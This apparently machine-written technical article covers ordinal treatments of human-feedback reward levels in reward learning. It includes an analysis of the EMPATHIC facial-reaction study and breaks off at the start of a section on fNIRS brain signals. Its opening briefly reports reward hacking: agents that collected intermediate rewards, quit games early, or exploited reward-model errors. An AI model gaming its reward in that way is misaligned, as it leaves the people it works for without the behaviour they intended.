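# Treating human feedback reward levels as ordered classes in reward learning

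## Unordered, ordered and numeric reward levels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives each piece of behaviour a number, and trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Good reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a self-driving car in a busy city. It also describes agents that maximised badly designed reward functions. Some collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

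A reward model replaces the hand-written rule. People judge samples of behaviour or text, a model (usually a neural network) learns to predict those judgements, and the agent then trains to maximise the model's scores. Developers can build the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it separately from the agent. It can also score far more behaviour than people judged. But the agent will also exploit the reward model's mistakes, so it matters which ones training removes.

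Human feedback includes comparisons of two stretches of behaviour, verdicts of good or bad, numeric scores and plain-language comments. Much of it comes in reward levels, which are the small set of values or grades that a person's feedback can take. Examples are a star rating, a choice between "slightly better" and "much better", and a reaction to an event worth -5, -1 or +6. Designers of rating forms usually offer only a few grades because few people could say whether a chatbot's answer deserves 3.7 or 3.8.

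The simplest common design has only two outcomes: response A is better, or response B is. Reward models for chatbots usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which pushes the preferred response's reward above the other's. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the probabilities. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that annotators increasingly record how much better one response is, and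 that the two-outcome formula cannot use this information.

### Three readings of the same label

Suppose a person rates a clip of a robot's behaviour from 1 to 5. A model can treat the five levels as unordered classes, so that 5 is no nearer to 4 than to 1. It can treat them as ordered classes, with a known ranking but unknown distances between levels. Or it can treat them as numbers, so that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5.

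Statisticians distinguish nominal, ordinal and interval quantities. Frank and Hall used outdoor temperature to illustrate the differences in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification* (2001). Hot, Mild and Cool are ordinal values because they have an order but, unlike temperatures on the Fahrenheit interval scale, no equal units that would allow subtraction.

Treating ratings as either unordered classes or numbers has drawbacks. Christensen (2016), in *Analysis of ordinal data with cumulative link models*, a guide to statistical software, notes that analyzing ordered levels as unordered discards information, while analyzing them as numbers is in a sense over-confident because it relies on distances that are generally unknown. An experimenter may fix an event's value at -5 or +6, but those numbers need not measure how much more strongly a person reacts to one event than to another.

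### What cross-entropy leaves out

The standard way to predict unordered classes is a network with one output per class. Each output is a logit, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits u(1), …, u(K) into probabilities:

p(k) = e^(u(k)) / (e^(u(1)) + … + e^(u(K))).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where y is the true class and the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the true class and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

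The cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), depends only on the probability a model gives the true level y, not on how the rest is spread over the other levels. If a clip's true level is 4 out of 5 and the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.3, the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.204 whether the other 0.7 is on level 3 or level 1. The expected error, however, is 0.7 levels in the first case (0.7 × 1) and 2.1 levels in the second (0.7 × 3). *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026), a comparison of losses for forecasting numbers of fires, makes this objection to cross-entropy. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) raises it for grades of disease severity, and modifies cross-entropy with a matrix of penalties so that more serious misclassifications count for more.

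The gradient also does not depend on the order of the levels. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, so a probability of 0.7 on a wrong level pushes that level's logit down equally hard whether it is level 3 or level 1. Shuffling the names of the levels before training and restoring them afterwards would not change the loss at any point in training.

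### When cross-entropy is enough

The example shows the loss on a single label, but a model trains on many. Suppose that people shown similar clips choose level 3 seven times in ten and level 4 three times in ten. A model that puts 0.7 on level 1 has a loss of only 1.204 when the label is 4, but a very large loss when the label is 3, because it gave level 3 almost no probability. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so training shifts the model's probability from level 1 to level 3 without any information about which level is nearer to 4.

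Yamasaki (2026) explains in *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* that minimising a loss such as cross-entropy over the whole population recovers the true probabilities if the model is flexible enough to represent them, and that the loss works well on its own with a large training set. Different errors can be penalised differently afterwards, when choosing a single level from the predicted probabilities. Suppose these are 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for levels 1 to 5. If every error has the same penalty, the best choice is the most probable level, 1. If the penalty is how many levels the choice is from the true one, the best choice is the median, 2. If it is the square of that distance, the best choice is the level nearest the mean of 2.55, which is 3. A reward model can also average the level values, weighted by their probabilities, to obtain one score for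 an agent to maximise.

This is a strong argument, and it limits the case for order to situations where one of the argument's conditions fails. The most common failure is a shortage of data, because human feedback is expensive. A model that must learn from a few hundred ratings that levels 3 and 4 tend to occur together will make errors that a model with the ranking built in can avoid. Yamasaki describes this as a trade-off between variance, the error from having only a small sample, and bias, the error from a false assumption. Building in the order reduces variance but adds bias wherever the assumed pattern does not hold.

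In this pattern, probability falls on both sides of a single peak. For example, people who usually answer "agree" sometimes answer "neutral" and rarely "strongly disagree". Yamasaki estimated how often this holds in 21 data sets. In 11 of them, the estimated probabilities had a single peak for more than 90 per cent of inputs; in the worst, which had ten levels, the figure was 23 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for random probabilities over ten levels. However, 16 of the data sets were made by dividing a numeric quantity into bins, which makes an orderly pattern likely. In the other five, which came with their own levels, the share ranged from 74 to 100 per cent. Feedback from people who disagree sharply could look different. If half the raters love a joke and half hate it, the ratings peak at both ends, and a model that allows only one peak will describe them badly.

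Order also matters when the model is too constrained to represent the true probabilities, however many ratings it is trained on. Some error then remains, and cross-entropy does not favour errors between neighbouring levels over errors between distant ones. If mistaking a dangerous action for an excellent one does far more harm than mistaking a good one for excellent, developers may want training to use the model's limited capacity to prevent the more harmful mistake. Changing how a level is chosen from the predicted probabilities after training cannot correct the probabilities themselves.

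### Squared error on level numbers

The oldest way to account for the order of the levels is to number them and predict the number. With squared error, (prediction − true level)², predicting 3 when the true level is 4 gives an error of 1, and predicting 1 gives an error of 9. The method is simple and outputs a single score, which is convenient for a reward model.

Treating the levels as numbers also assumes that the gaps between them are known. Numbering "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 2 makes the second preference twice as strong as the first, and training will fit that ratio whether or not the raters intended it. Christensen adds that a linear regression can predict values beyond the ends of the scale, and that its statistical tests become unreliable when many answers are at the lowest or highest level.

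Even when the goal is to predict levels with low squared error, training on squared error may not be the best choice. In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) derived a threshold-based loss for this goal, and it outperformed ordinary least squares on seven of nine data sets.

### A yes/no question at each boundary

Frank and Hall used the order of the levels without assigning them numeric values. For K levels, they trained K − 1 separate classifiers to estimate the probability that the level is above 1, above 2, and so on up to K − 1. The probability of the lowest level is one minus the probability of being above it, and the probability of the highest level is the probability of being above level K − 1. For a middle level k, they multiplied P(above k − 1) by 1 − P(above k). They then chose the level with the largest result.

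Frank and Hall tested the method with a decision-tree learner on 29 data sets, dividing each into three, five and ten levels. They first compared it with the same learner using unordered classes. With three levels, the ordered version was significantly more accurate on 15 data sets and significantly less accurate on none. It was significantly better on 17 and worse on one with five levels, and better on 22 and worse on two with ten. Accuracy gave no credit for near misses, so order helped the learner find the exact level more often, as the argument from scarce data would predict. They also compared the method with a standard scheme that trains one yes/no classifier per class. The ordered method had a slight advantage with three levels (better on ten data sets, worse on seven) and a large one with ten (better on 25, worse on two). Because they lacked data sets with genuine grades, they created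 all the levels by binning numeric targets, which may have favoured methods that assume an order.

The product formula can give the three levels probabilities that add up to more than 1. If the chance of being above level 1 is 0.82 and the chance of being above level 2 is 0.38, level 2 should have probability 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, but the formula gives 0.82 × 0.62 = 0.51. Separate classifiers can also contradict each other by giving a higher chance of being above level 2 than of being above level 1. *Ordinal Regression by Extended Binary Classification* (Li and Lin, 2006) trained a single classifier on all the boundary questions together and predicted the level as one plus the number of yes answers.

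A network with softmax outputs can give consistent answers to the boundary questions, because the total probability up to each boundary never decreases from one boundary to the next. *Beyond MSE* (2025), which applies the idea to forecasting, computes these totals and sums a yes/no cross-entropy over all the boundaries. For the clip with true level 4, the loss is now 1.204 when 0.7 is on level 3, because only the boundary between 3 and 4 has a wrong answer. When 0.7 is on level 1, three boundaries have wrong answers and the loss is 3 × 1.204 = 3.612. The loss depends on the number of boundaries crossed, so the levels don't have to be assigned numeric values.

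### A latent score with thresholds

The classical statistical treatment goes back to McCullagh (1980), who proposed a class of regression models that use the order of the levels without assigning them scores. In the version now known as the ordered logit, the model computes one latent score s, a hidden number, for each input. Thresholds t(1) < t(2) < … < t(K−1) cut the line of possible scores into K intervals, one per level, and the logistic function gives the chance of falling at or below each level:

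P(level ≤ k) = σ(t(k) − s).

The probability of a single level is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities. With three levels, thresholds at -1 and 1, and a score of 0.5, the probability of level 1 is σ(−1.5) = 0.18. The probability of level 2 or below is σ(0.5) = 0.62, so level 2 has 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44 and level 3 has the remaining 0.38. Raising the score moves probability towards level 3. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the true level's probability, as in cross-entropy, but the score and thresholds now determine all the level probabilities. Training fits the thresholds to the data along with the score, so the levels can have different widths.

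The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of ordinal regression with two levels, one threshold at zero, and the difference in reward as the score. Afsharrad and colleagues add more thresholds on that difference to handle graded preferences.

In a small wine experiment, nine judges gave 72 bitterness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and Christensen estimated how leaving the juice in contact with the grape skins affected the ratings. Four separate yes/no regressions, one per boundary between ratings, gave effects between 1.01 and 1.48, with standard errors from 0.51 to 1.14. A single ordered logit, which uses one shared score for all the boundaries, gave an effect of 1.21 with a standard error of 0.45. This estimate is more precise than any of the four because it pools the evidence from every boundary.

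The drawback is that this model assumes each feature has the same effect at every boundary, which statisticians call proportional odds. The assumption looks reasonable for the wine but may not be for chatbot replies. A factual error could move a reply from good to bad, while the absence of errors does little to raise a good reply to excellent, and one score with fixed thresholds cannot represent that difference.

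The all-threshold loss keeps the score and the thresholds but drops the requirement that they define a probability for each level. It checks the score against every threshold in turn and adds a penalty for each one that the score is on the wrong side of. With a logistic penalty the formula is

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−d(k) (s − t(k)))), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

where d(k) is +1 if the true level lies above threshold k and −1 if it does not. The penalty is smooth, so a threshold on the correct side still adds a little when the score is close to it. With thresholds at -1 and 1, suppose the true level is 1 and the score is 3, far up in the range of level 3. The ordered logit's loss is 4.02. The all-threshold loss is 4.02 for the threshold at -1 plus 2.13 for the threshold at 1, or 6.15 in total. Each further threshold on the wrong side makes the loss climb faster.

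*Loss Functions for Preference Levels* (Rennie and Srebro, 2005) compared the all-threshold loss with three alternatives on film ratings from the recommendation website MovieLens: unordered classes, least squares, and an immediate-threshold loss, which checks only the thresholds on either side of the true level. The all-threshold loss had the lowest average error in levels, by a margin far beyond chance (p < 10⁻¹⁶). It also predicted the smallest share of ratings wrongly, but the evidence for that lead was much weaker (p < 0.14, which most researchers would not call significant). One would expect this from a loss that penalizes errors more the further they are from the true level, because it aims to make errors smaller as well as fewer. Least squares was off by 1.33 levels on average, while the other losses were off by less than 0.8. An error that large on a five-star scale may reflect that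 particular regression more than squared error in general. Rennie and Srebro also suggested learning separate thresholds for each user, since two people who like a film equally may give it different ratings.

Pedregosa and colleagues call a training loss Fisher consistent if minimising it over the whole population also minimises the error of interest. They show that, under mild conditions, the all-threshold loss and the ordered logit are Fisher consistent when that error is the number of levels by which a prediction misses. Cross-entropy is too, in effect, if one predicts the median of the recovered probabilities, so unlimited data would not favour either the ordered losses or cross-entropy. The proof assumes that the distances to the thresholds can vary freely from one input to the next, so the guarantee needs further assumptions for a model with one score and fixed thresholds.

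### Measures of success

Researchers judge predicted levels by several measures, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Exact accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true level. Within-one-level accuracy also accepts the neighbouring levels, and Afsharrad and colleagues report about 85 per cent for preference strength. Short scales inflate this measure, since a model that always predicts the middle of three levels scores 100 per cent. Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between the predicted and true levels. It treats the levels as equally spaced, even when the training loss does not.

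Kendall's rank correlation depends only on order. It is the number of item pairs that the predictions rank in the same order as the true levels, minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means complete reversal. Levels produce many ties, which variants of the measure treat differently. The simple version counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement.

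Take four clips with true levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-level scale, and two models that rate them:

| Predicted levels | Exact accuracy | Within one level | Mean absolute error | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The model that predicts 1, 2, 3 and 1 has higher exact accuracy and lower mean absolute error than the model that is always one level too high. But it gives the fourth clip, which is the best, the lowest level, so anyone who used it to choose the best clip would choose the third. The other model correctly rates the fourth clip highest, even though none of its predictions are exact.

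## A sign term for facial reactions (EMPATHIC)

People often frown, nod or smile while watching a machine, without meaning to instruct it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to infer from such reactions how much money an event had just earned or lost the viewer. The possible amounts were -5, -1 and +6. They treated these as three unordered classes with the usual cross-entropy loss, then added a sign term, which depends only on whether the prediction has the correct sign. They wrote that this addition "reintroduces the ordinality of the reward classes". This seems to be the first paper to use a sign term for reward levels.

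Earlier researchers had mostly classified facial reactions as good or bad. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, who trained a computer player of the platform game Infinite Mario by pressing keys for positive or negative feedback. A network then learned to predict the sign of the feedback from the visitor's face. Visitors who were told beforehand that their expressions would help train the player tended to exaggerate them, which made their faces easier to read. Cui and colleagues wanted spontaneous reactions, so they did not tell participants this, and they had their network predict the size of a loss as well as its sign.

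### The Robotaxi game

The participants watched Robotaxi, a simulation in which a bus drives around an 8×8 grid. The reward is +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 otherwise. The map holds at most two objects of each type, and when the bus reaches one, another appears elsewhere two steps later.

A competent driver would have shown the observers very few crashes, so Cui and colleagues made the bus switch at random between three plans: heading for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It picked a plan after every pickup or crash, and had a 0.1 chance of picking again at each step in between. They guessed that occasional changes of course would break people's expectations and draw stronger reactions.

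Each participant began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a bus for each of three sessions. The bus earned them $6 per passenger and lost them $1 per roadblock and $5 per parked car. At the end, participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. This payment justifies using the game's rewards as labels for faces, since a person who has just lost $5 presumably minds more than one who has lost $1. It does not guarantee that the face shows five times as much displeasure, or even visibly more.

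Seventeen people took part, most of them computer science students, with an average age of 20. Each practised driving the bus and then watched three episodes of 200 steps. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

Before training a network, the six authors tried the task themselves. They watched the recorded faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three object types by reward. Their average Kendall correlations with the true ranking ranged from -0.18 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.21. Random ranking would average 0. Only the best author's score remained significant after a correction for testing six people. The faces seem to contain information about the rewards, but most of the authors could not extract it reliably.

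### From video to three probabilities

Cui and colleagues processed the video at 30 frames a second with OpenFace 2.0, a program for analysing faces. It measured the activity of facial action units (movements of particular muscles, such as those that lower the eyebrows) and the position and angle of the head. To detect nods and head shakes, they subtracted a running average from the head measurements and computed how fast the remainder oscillated. They then merged neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each feature.

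The network's input was a window of 13 merged frames starting at the event, so each prediction came with a short delay. One layer compressed the facial features into 64 numbers and another compressed the head features into 32. Further layers turned these 96 numbers into logits for -5, -1 and +6. The network never received the state of the game, so the researchers could later try it on a different task.

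The researchers trained the network only on events with a non-zero reward, because successive moments of video look almost identical. If one has a reward of -5 and the next has 0, the network gets contradictory labels for nearly the same face. The researchers also tried to predict other quantities at every step, such as the expected future reward, mostly with squared error. Those models overfitted and never beat a constant prediction on new data. This is only weak evidence against treating feedback as numbers, because those models predicted different quantities and were all affected by the contradictory labels.

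### The loss and its factorisation

For an event with true level y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) − λ1 log P(sign of y) + λ2 ‖a − o‖.

The term −log p(y) is cross-entropy over the three levels. The sign term is cross-entropy over two classes, with -5 and -1 merged into one negative class. The last term measures the distance between manual annotations, a, and an extra output of the network, o. Two authors had annotated when each participant smiled, pouted, raised the eyebrows, frowned, nodded, shook the head or rolled the eyes, and whether the reaction looked positive, negative or neutral. Predicting these annotations was meant to help the network find useful features in a small data set. The values λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 1 came from a random search over many settings.

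The paper says that the two-class prediction comes from the three logits but does not give the rule. The natural assumption is that the negative probabilities are summed, so that P(negative) = p(−5) + p(−1), and the calculations here rely on it. The probability of a level is then the probability of its sign times the probability of the level given that sign, and the cross-entropy and sign terms together become

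−(1 + λ1) log P(correct sign) − log P(level given sign).

Plain cross-entropy gives the sign and the level within the sign a weight of 1 each. With λ1 = 2, the sign has three times the weight of the level.

Suppose the bus hits a parked car, so the true level is -5. One prediction gives the levels -5, -1 and +6 probabilities of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which mostly favours a small loss. Another gives them (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which mostly favours a gain. Cross-entropy is −log 0.3 = 1.204 for both. The first prediction gives the negative levels a total probability of 0.9, so the sign term adds −2 log 0.9 = 0.211 and the sum is 1.415. The second gives them 0.4, so the sign term adds 1.833 and the sum is 3.037.

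There is only one positive level, so a passenger's level is certain once the sign is known, and the loss is −3 log p(+6). Positive examples therefore count three times as much as under plain cross-entropy. This does not make the network overpredict +6, because negative examples also push against +6 three times as hard. Adding two copies of every positive example would make it overpredict +6, since the negative examples would keep their original weight. Like cross-entropy, the sign term is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies.

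The sign term can therefore help only when the model is limited or data are scarce, as they are here, with 17 people watching three episodes each. This argument depends on the summing assumption. If the two-class prediction used only the larger of the two negative logits, true frequencies of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 would give the negative sign a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the sign term would pull the network away from the true frequencies.

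### Pushes on the logits

The derivative of the loss shows how strongly one example pushes each logit up or down during training. The table gives these pushes for an event whose true level is -5, again in the order -5, -1, +6. Positive numbers are upward pushes.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy alone | With the sign term, λ1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | +1.00, 0.00, −1.00 |
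| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | +0.70, −0.60, −0.10 | +0.77, −0.47, −0.30 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | +0.70, −0.10, −0.60 | +1.60, +0.20, −1.80 |

The downward push on +6 is always three times as strong with the sign term. The push on -1 is more surprising, because it can change direction. Its formula is

push on −1 = p(−1) × (λ1 p(+6) / (1 − p(+6)) − 1),

which is positive whenever p(+6) is above 1/(1 + λ1), or 1/3 when λ1 is 2. In that range, training on a -5 event raises the logit of -1, a wrong answer, because it at least has the right sign. A network that has learned nothing and gives each level a third is exactly at the turning point, and a parked car does not move its -1 logit at all.

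The sign term also divides its upward push between the two negative levels in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model predicts probabilities of 0.02 for -5, 0.18 for -1 and 0.80 for +6 on a -5 event, the total push is 1.26 on -1 and 1.14 on -5, so the example raises the wrong negative level more than the right one. Cross-entropy reverses this as +6 loses probability, but the reversal might be incomplete if the data set is small and training stops early to avoid overfitting.

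### Only one of two boundaries

Three ordered levels have two boundaries, one between -5 and -1 and one between -1 and +6. The sign term uses only the second. Swapping the labels -5 and -1 throughout the training data would leave every two-class label unchanged, and a network with its two negative outputs also swapped would have the same loss as before. The loss therefore contains no information that -1 lies between -5 and +6. This holds for any rule that treats the two negative logits alike, not just for summing the probabilities.

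Cui and colleagues' claim about ordinality is partly right. Ignoring direction, three levels have three possible orders, depending on which one is in the middle. Merging the two negative levels rules out the order with +6 in the middle, but it allows both -5, -1, +6 and -1, -5, +6.

By contrast, the yes/no cross-entropy summed over all the boundaries covers both. The next table compares this boundary loss with EMPATHIC's cross-entropy and sign terms. In every row, the true level has probability 0.3, one wrong level has 0.6 and the other 0.1, so plain cross-entropy is always 1.204.

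| True level | Level given 0.6 | Cross-entropy plus sign term | Boundary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | -1 | 1.415 | 1.309 |
| -5 | +6 | 3.037 | 2.120 |
| -1 | -5 | 1.415 | 1.022 |
| -1 | +6 | 3.037 | 1.022 |
| +6 | -1 | 3.612 | 1.309 |
| +6 | -5 | 3.612 | 2.120 |

When the true level is -5, both losses penalise a prediction of +6 more than a prediction of -1, and the boundary loss is identical to cross-entropy plus a sign term with λ1 = 1. When the true level is +6, the losses differ because the sign term has no boundary between -5 and -1. Cross-entropy plus the sign term therefore penalises mistaking a passenger for a parked car no more than mistaking a passenger for a roadblock, although the car is two levels away and the roadblock is one.

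The rows for -1 show the benefit of the sign term more clearly. Both -5 and +6 are one level from -1, so the boundary loss treats the two mistakes as equal. But an agent that mistakes a roadblock for a parked car will still avoid it, while an agent that mistakes it for a passenger will drive into it on purpose. A developer who cares about what the agent does may well prefer a loss that treats the boundary at zero as special, even though the order of the levels alone gives no reason to.

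### The sign as the top of a hierarchy

The design is more exactly described as a small tree that first divides events into gains and losses, then divides the losses into -5 and -1. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) studied loss functions of this kind for classifying photographs, using trees such as the biological classification of species. Their hierarchical cross-entropy factorises a class's probability into one step per branching and gives each step its own weight. With a weight of 3 on the sign and 1 on the level within the sign, it reproduces EMPATHIC's cross-entropy and sign terms.

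Their results suggest that such a weighting makes mistakes less severe but can also make them more frequent. On iNaturalist'19, a set of photographs of 1,010 kinds of organism, plain cross-entropy got 44.0 per cent of test images wrong. The average severity of these mistakes, measured by how far up the tree the predicted and true classes first meet, was 2.43. When each step down the tree had about 0.61 of the weight of the step above, severity fell to 2.16 but the error rate rose to 52.1 per cent. A much gentler ratio of 0.90 lowered severity to 2.33 and left the error rate at 44.0 per cent. EMPATHIC's ratio of one third is steeper than either, although its tree has only two steps and the photographs' tree has many more.

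Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) report in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* that training on coarse classes with cross-entropy makes a network worse at telling fine classes apart, citing earlier work and their own initial experiments. They avoided this by training the coarse classifiers to agree with the fine classifier's predictions instead of with the labels. If the same thing happens with faces, the sign term would make -5 and -1 harder to distinguish. Image sets with hundreds of classes are very different from three reward levels, so the sign term would have to be tested to see whether it has this effect.

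When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the classes in the tree at random, the network became much worse at keeping its mistakes within the groups. A grouping apparently needs to match something visible in the input. EMPATHIC's grouping by sign does, but the reactions to -1 and -5 are so alike that they may be hard to tell apart. Cui and colleagues plotted how often each kind of event occurred around the start of each gesture, and the outlines for -1 and -5 were very similar in most of the plots. Frowns were associated with negative events and nods with positive ones. Smiles were common but not clearly associated with either, contrary to several earlier studies that had counted every smile as praise.

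These plots can support opposite conclusions about the sign term. If single gestures barely separate a small loss from a large one, it makes sense to use a limited network's capacity to predict the sign, which faces show more clearly. But extra training signal would then also help most with telling -1 from -5, and the sign term provides none because both rewards are negative.

### Ranking the objects from faces

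To test the network, Cui and colleagues held back one episode per participant and tried to rank the three object types from the participant's reactions. Each of the six possible rankings assigns a reward level to the object the bus has just touched, and the network gives that level a probability. The method multiplies these probabilities over all the events in an episode to score how well each ranking explains the reactions, then picks the ranking with the highest score.

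Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). This output multiplies the weight of the correct ranking, which has the car at -5, by 0.45. It multiplies the weight of a ranking with the two negatives swapped by 0.40, and that of any ranking that assigns +6 to the car by 0.15. One such event therefore provides considerable evidence about whether cars are bad, but almost none about how bad they are.

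On the held-back episodes, the network's rankings were significantly better than random (p = 0.0024 with the gesture annotations in training, p = 0.0207 without them). The researchers averaged over four training runs to reduce the effect of chance. This is good evidence that the faces of people who were not trying to teach contain usable information about reward.

The network could have passed the test by learning only the sign of the reward, so the result is not evidence that it learned three ordered levels. The test compared Kendall's correlation with 0, the average for random rankings. A ranking that puts passengers on top but swaps roadblocks and cars gets two pairs of objects right and one wrong, for a correlation of 1/3. A network that always put passengers on top and ordered the other two at random would average 2/3.

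Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on the two negatives, started the method with a strong prior belief in one ranking and tested whether held-back reactions could correct it. They tried six priors, repeating the experiment 100 times, and the method recovered the true ranking for four of them. The hardest prior to recover from gave a probability of 0.9 to the ranking with the negatives swapped.

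In the example above, the other five rankings share the remaining 0.1, so the correct one starts at 0.02 and the odds against it are 45 to 1. Each parked-car event with the output (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) improves the correct ranking's odds by a factor of only 0.45/0.40 = 1.125, so overturning the initial odds would take 33 such events. If the same initial odds favoured a ranking with cars at +6, each event would improve the correct ranking's odds by a factor of 3, and four events would be enough. These probabilities are invented, but any network that separates positive from negative rewards well but distinguishes poorly among the negative ones will behave this way.

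None of this shows whether the sign term helped or hurt. Cui and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a model to find out what each contributes. They compared the full model with one that lacked the gesture annotations, one that used only facial features and one that used only head movement, but every version kept the sign term. Their random search selected λ1 = 2, so some weight on the sign may have been useful. However, the search also varied the network's size, learning rate and input window, and Cui and colleagues do not report whether λ1 could be zero. A fair comparison would require training the same network with λ1 = 0, with λ1 = 2 and with a term for each boundary, and reporting separately how often each version confuses -5 with -1.

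### Live trials and a sorting robot

Cui and colleagues also let the bus learn from live reactions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited ten friends and ran the trials in people's homes, without payment or the practice drive. None of the ten had contributed training data. After each reaction, the bus updated its probabilities for the six rankings, then followed a nearly optimal plan for the most probable one. In nine of the ten trials, it earned more than a bus driving at random would have. In seven, the rankings that lead to optimal behaviour ended with the highest probability.

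The dropped payments probably made the reactions weaker, so the result is encouraging for the method as a whole. But it again gives little evidence about whether the method ranks the negative outcomes correctly. A bus will drive well if its ranking puts passengers first, even if roadblocks and cars are in the wrong order, and the paper describes beliefs split between the correct ranking and the swapped one as a form of success.

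In a test on another task, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects on a table. Putting an aluminium can into the recycling bin earned $2, putting anything else there cost $1, and leaving the bin empty earned nothing. The researchers removed the three-class loss and kept only the two-class output, which they treated as a positivity score. They averaged this score over each movement of the arm and over all participants who saw it. The resulting ranking of eight movements had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the ranking by money earned (p = 0.034).

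This result is the strongest evidence for attending to the sign. The sorting task has gains and losses but nothing like the difference between a $1 crash and a $5 crash, and what the network had learned about gains and losses from a driving game carried over to a robot arm. Still, the test covered only eight movements, and their average scores ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163. If the score is the probability of a positive event, the network rated all eight movements as more likely bad than good, including the ones that earned $2. Long stretches in which nothing happened may have lowered the averages. An agent could have used the scores to rank the movements, but neither zero nor even odds would have separated the good ones from the bad.

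### The price of swapping the negatives

Confusing −1 with −5 matters when an agent must accept one of them. Suppose a bus can reach a passenger, worth +6, only by driving through either a roadblock (−1) or a parked car (−5). The roadblock route totals 5 and the car route totals 1. An agent that has the two negatives swapped ranks the car route higher, so it hits the car and earns 1 instead of 5.

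A reward model that is merely unsure does less damage. If it assigns equal probability to -5 and -1 for both obstacles, each obstacle has an expected score of -3 and each route an expected score of 3. An agent that maximises the expected score then has no reason to prefer either route, and would earn 3 on average by choosing at random.

The bus rarely faces this choice in Robotaxi, because on an open grid it can usually go round an obstacle in two extra steps. Cui and colleagues computed the bus's plans with a discount factor of 0.95, which makes a reward worth 5 per cent less for each step of delay. Two extra steps therefore reduce the value of a passenger by at most 6 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.59, which is less than even a $1 crash costs. The bus will go round both kinds of obstacle, and its earnings would hardly change if the network could not tell them apart. The sign term suits a task like this,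 but it would be much less suitable for a delivery robot in a crowded corridor, which must often decide whether to brush against a wall or a person.

### Later use

Few later papers appear to have adopted the sign term. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2021), by the same researchers, repeats the claim about ordinality and the three main results. Others have taken up the broader idea of learning from reactions. *REACT* (2024) provides two data sets of people's reactions to robots together with their explicit evaluations, and *Why the face?* (2025) explores whether bystanders' reactions can reveal a robot's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) cites EMPATHIC but takes its feedback from brain signals instead of faces.

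## Brain signals read as classes or as a number

A fair comparison of classes and numbers requires one set of feedback labelled both ways. *Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) provides one, using brain activity instead of faces. The researchers trained models to predict how well an agent was performing from the brain signals of a person watching or controlling it. The models predicted performance as one of two classes, one of three classes, or a continuous error.

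Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much of it returns. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that does not, so the measurements track blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in attention and decisions. The equipment fits in a headband, and people can give feedback without speaking or moving, but the signal lags behind events by about 5 to 7 seconds.

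### Three tasks, watched or controlled

The 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, saw three simulated tasks: a robot arm that places a cube at a marked goal, a spacecraft that lands between two flags (Lunar Lander), and a bird that flies through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Each task had a passive version, in which participants watched an agent, and an active version, in which they controlled it with a keyboard or game controller. Each person completed three or four of the six conditions, for 2 to 5 minutes each, and every condition had at least ten participants. The researchers excluded two people from the analysis because of technical problems or because they did not consent to the release of their data.

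In the passive conditions, the agent started with a near-optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions). At a random point, it could switch to worse behaviour, which lasted until the end of the episode. Santaniello and colleagues call the moment of the switch the point of failure.

### Two classes, three classes and an error

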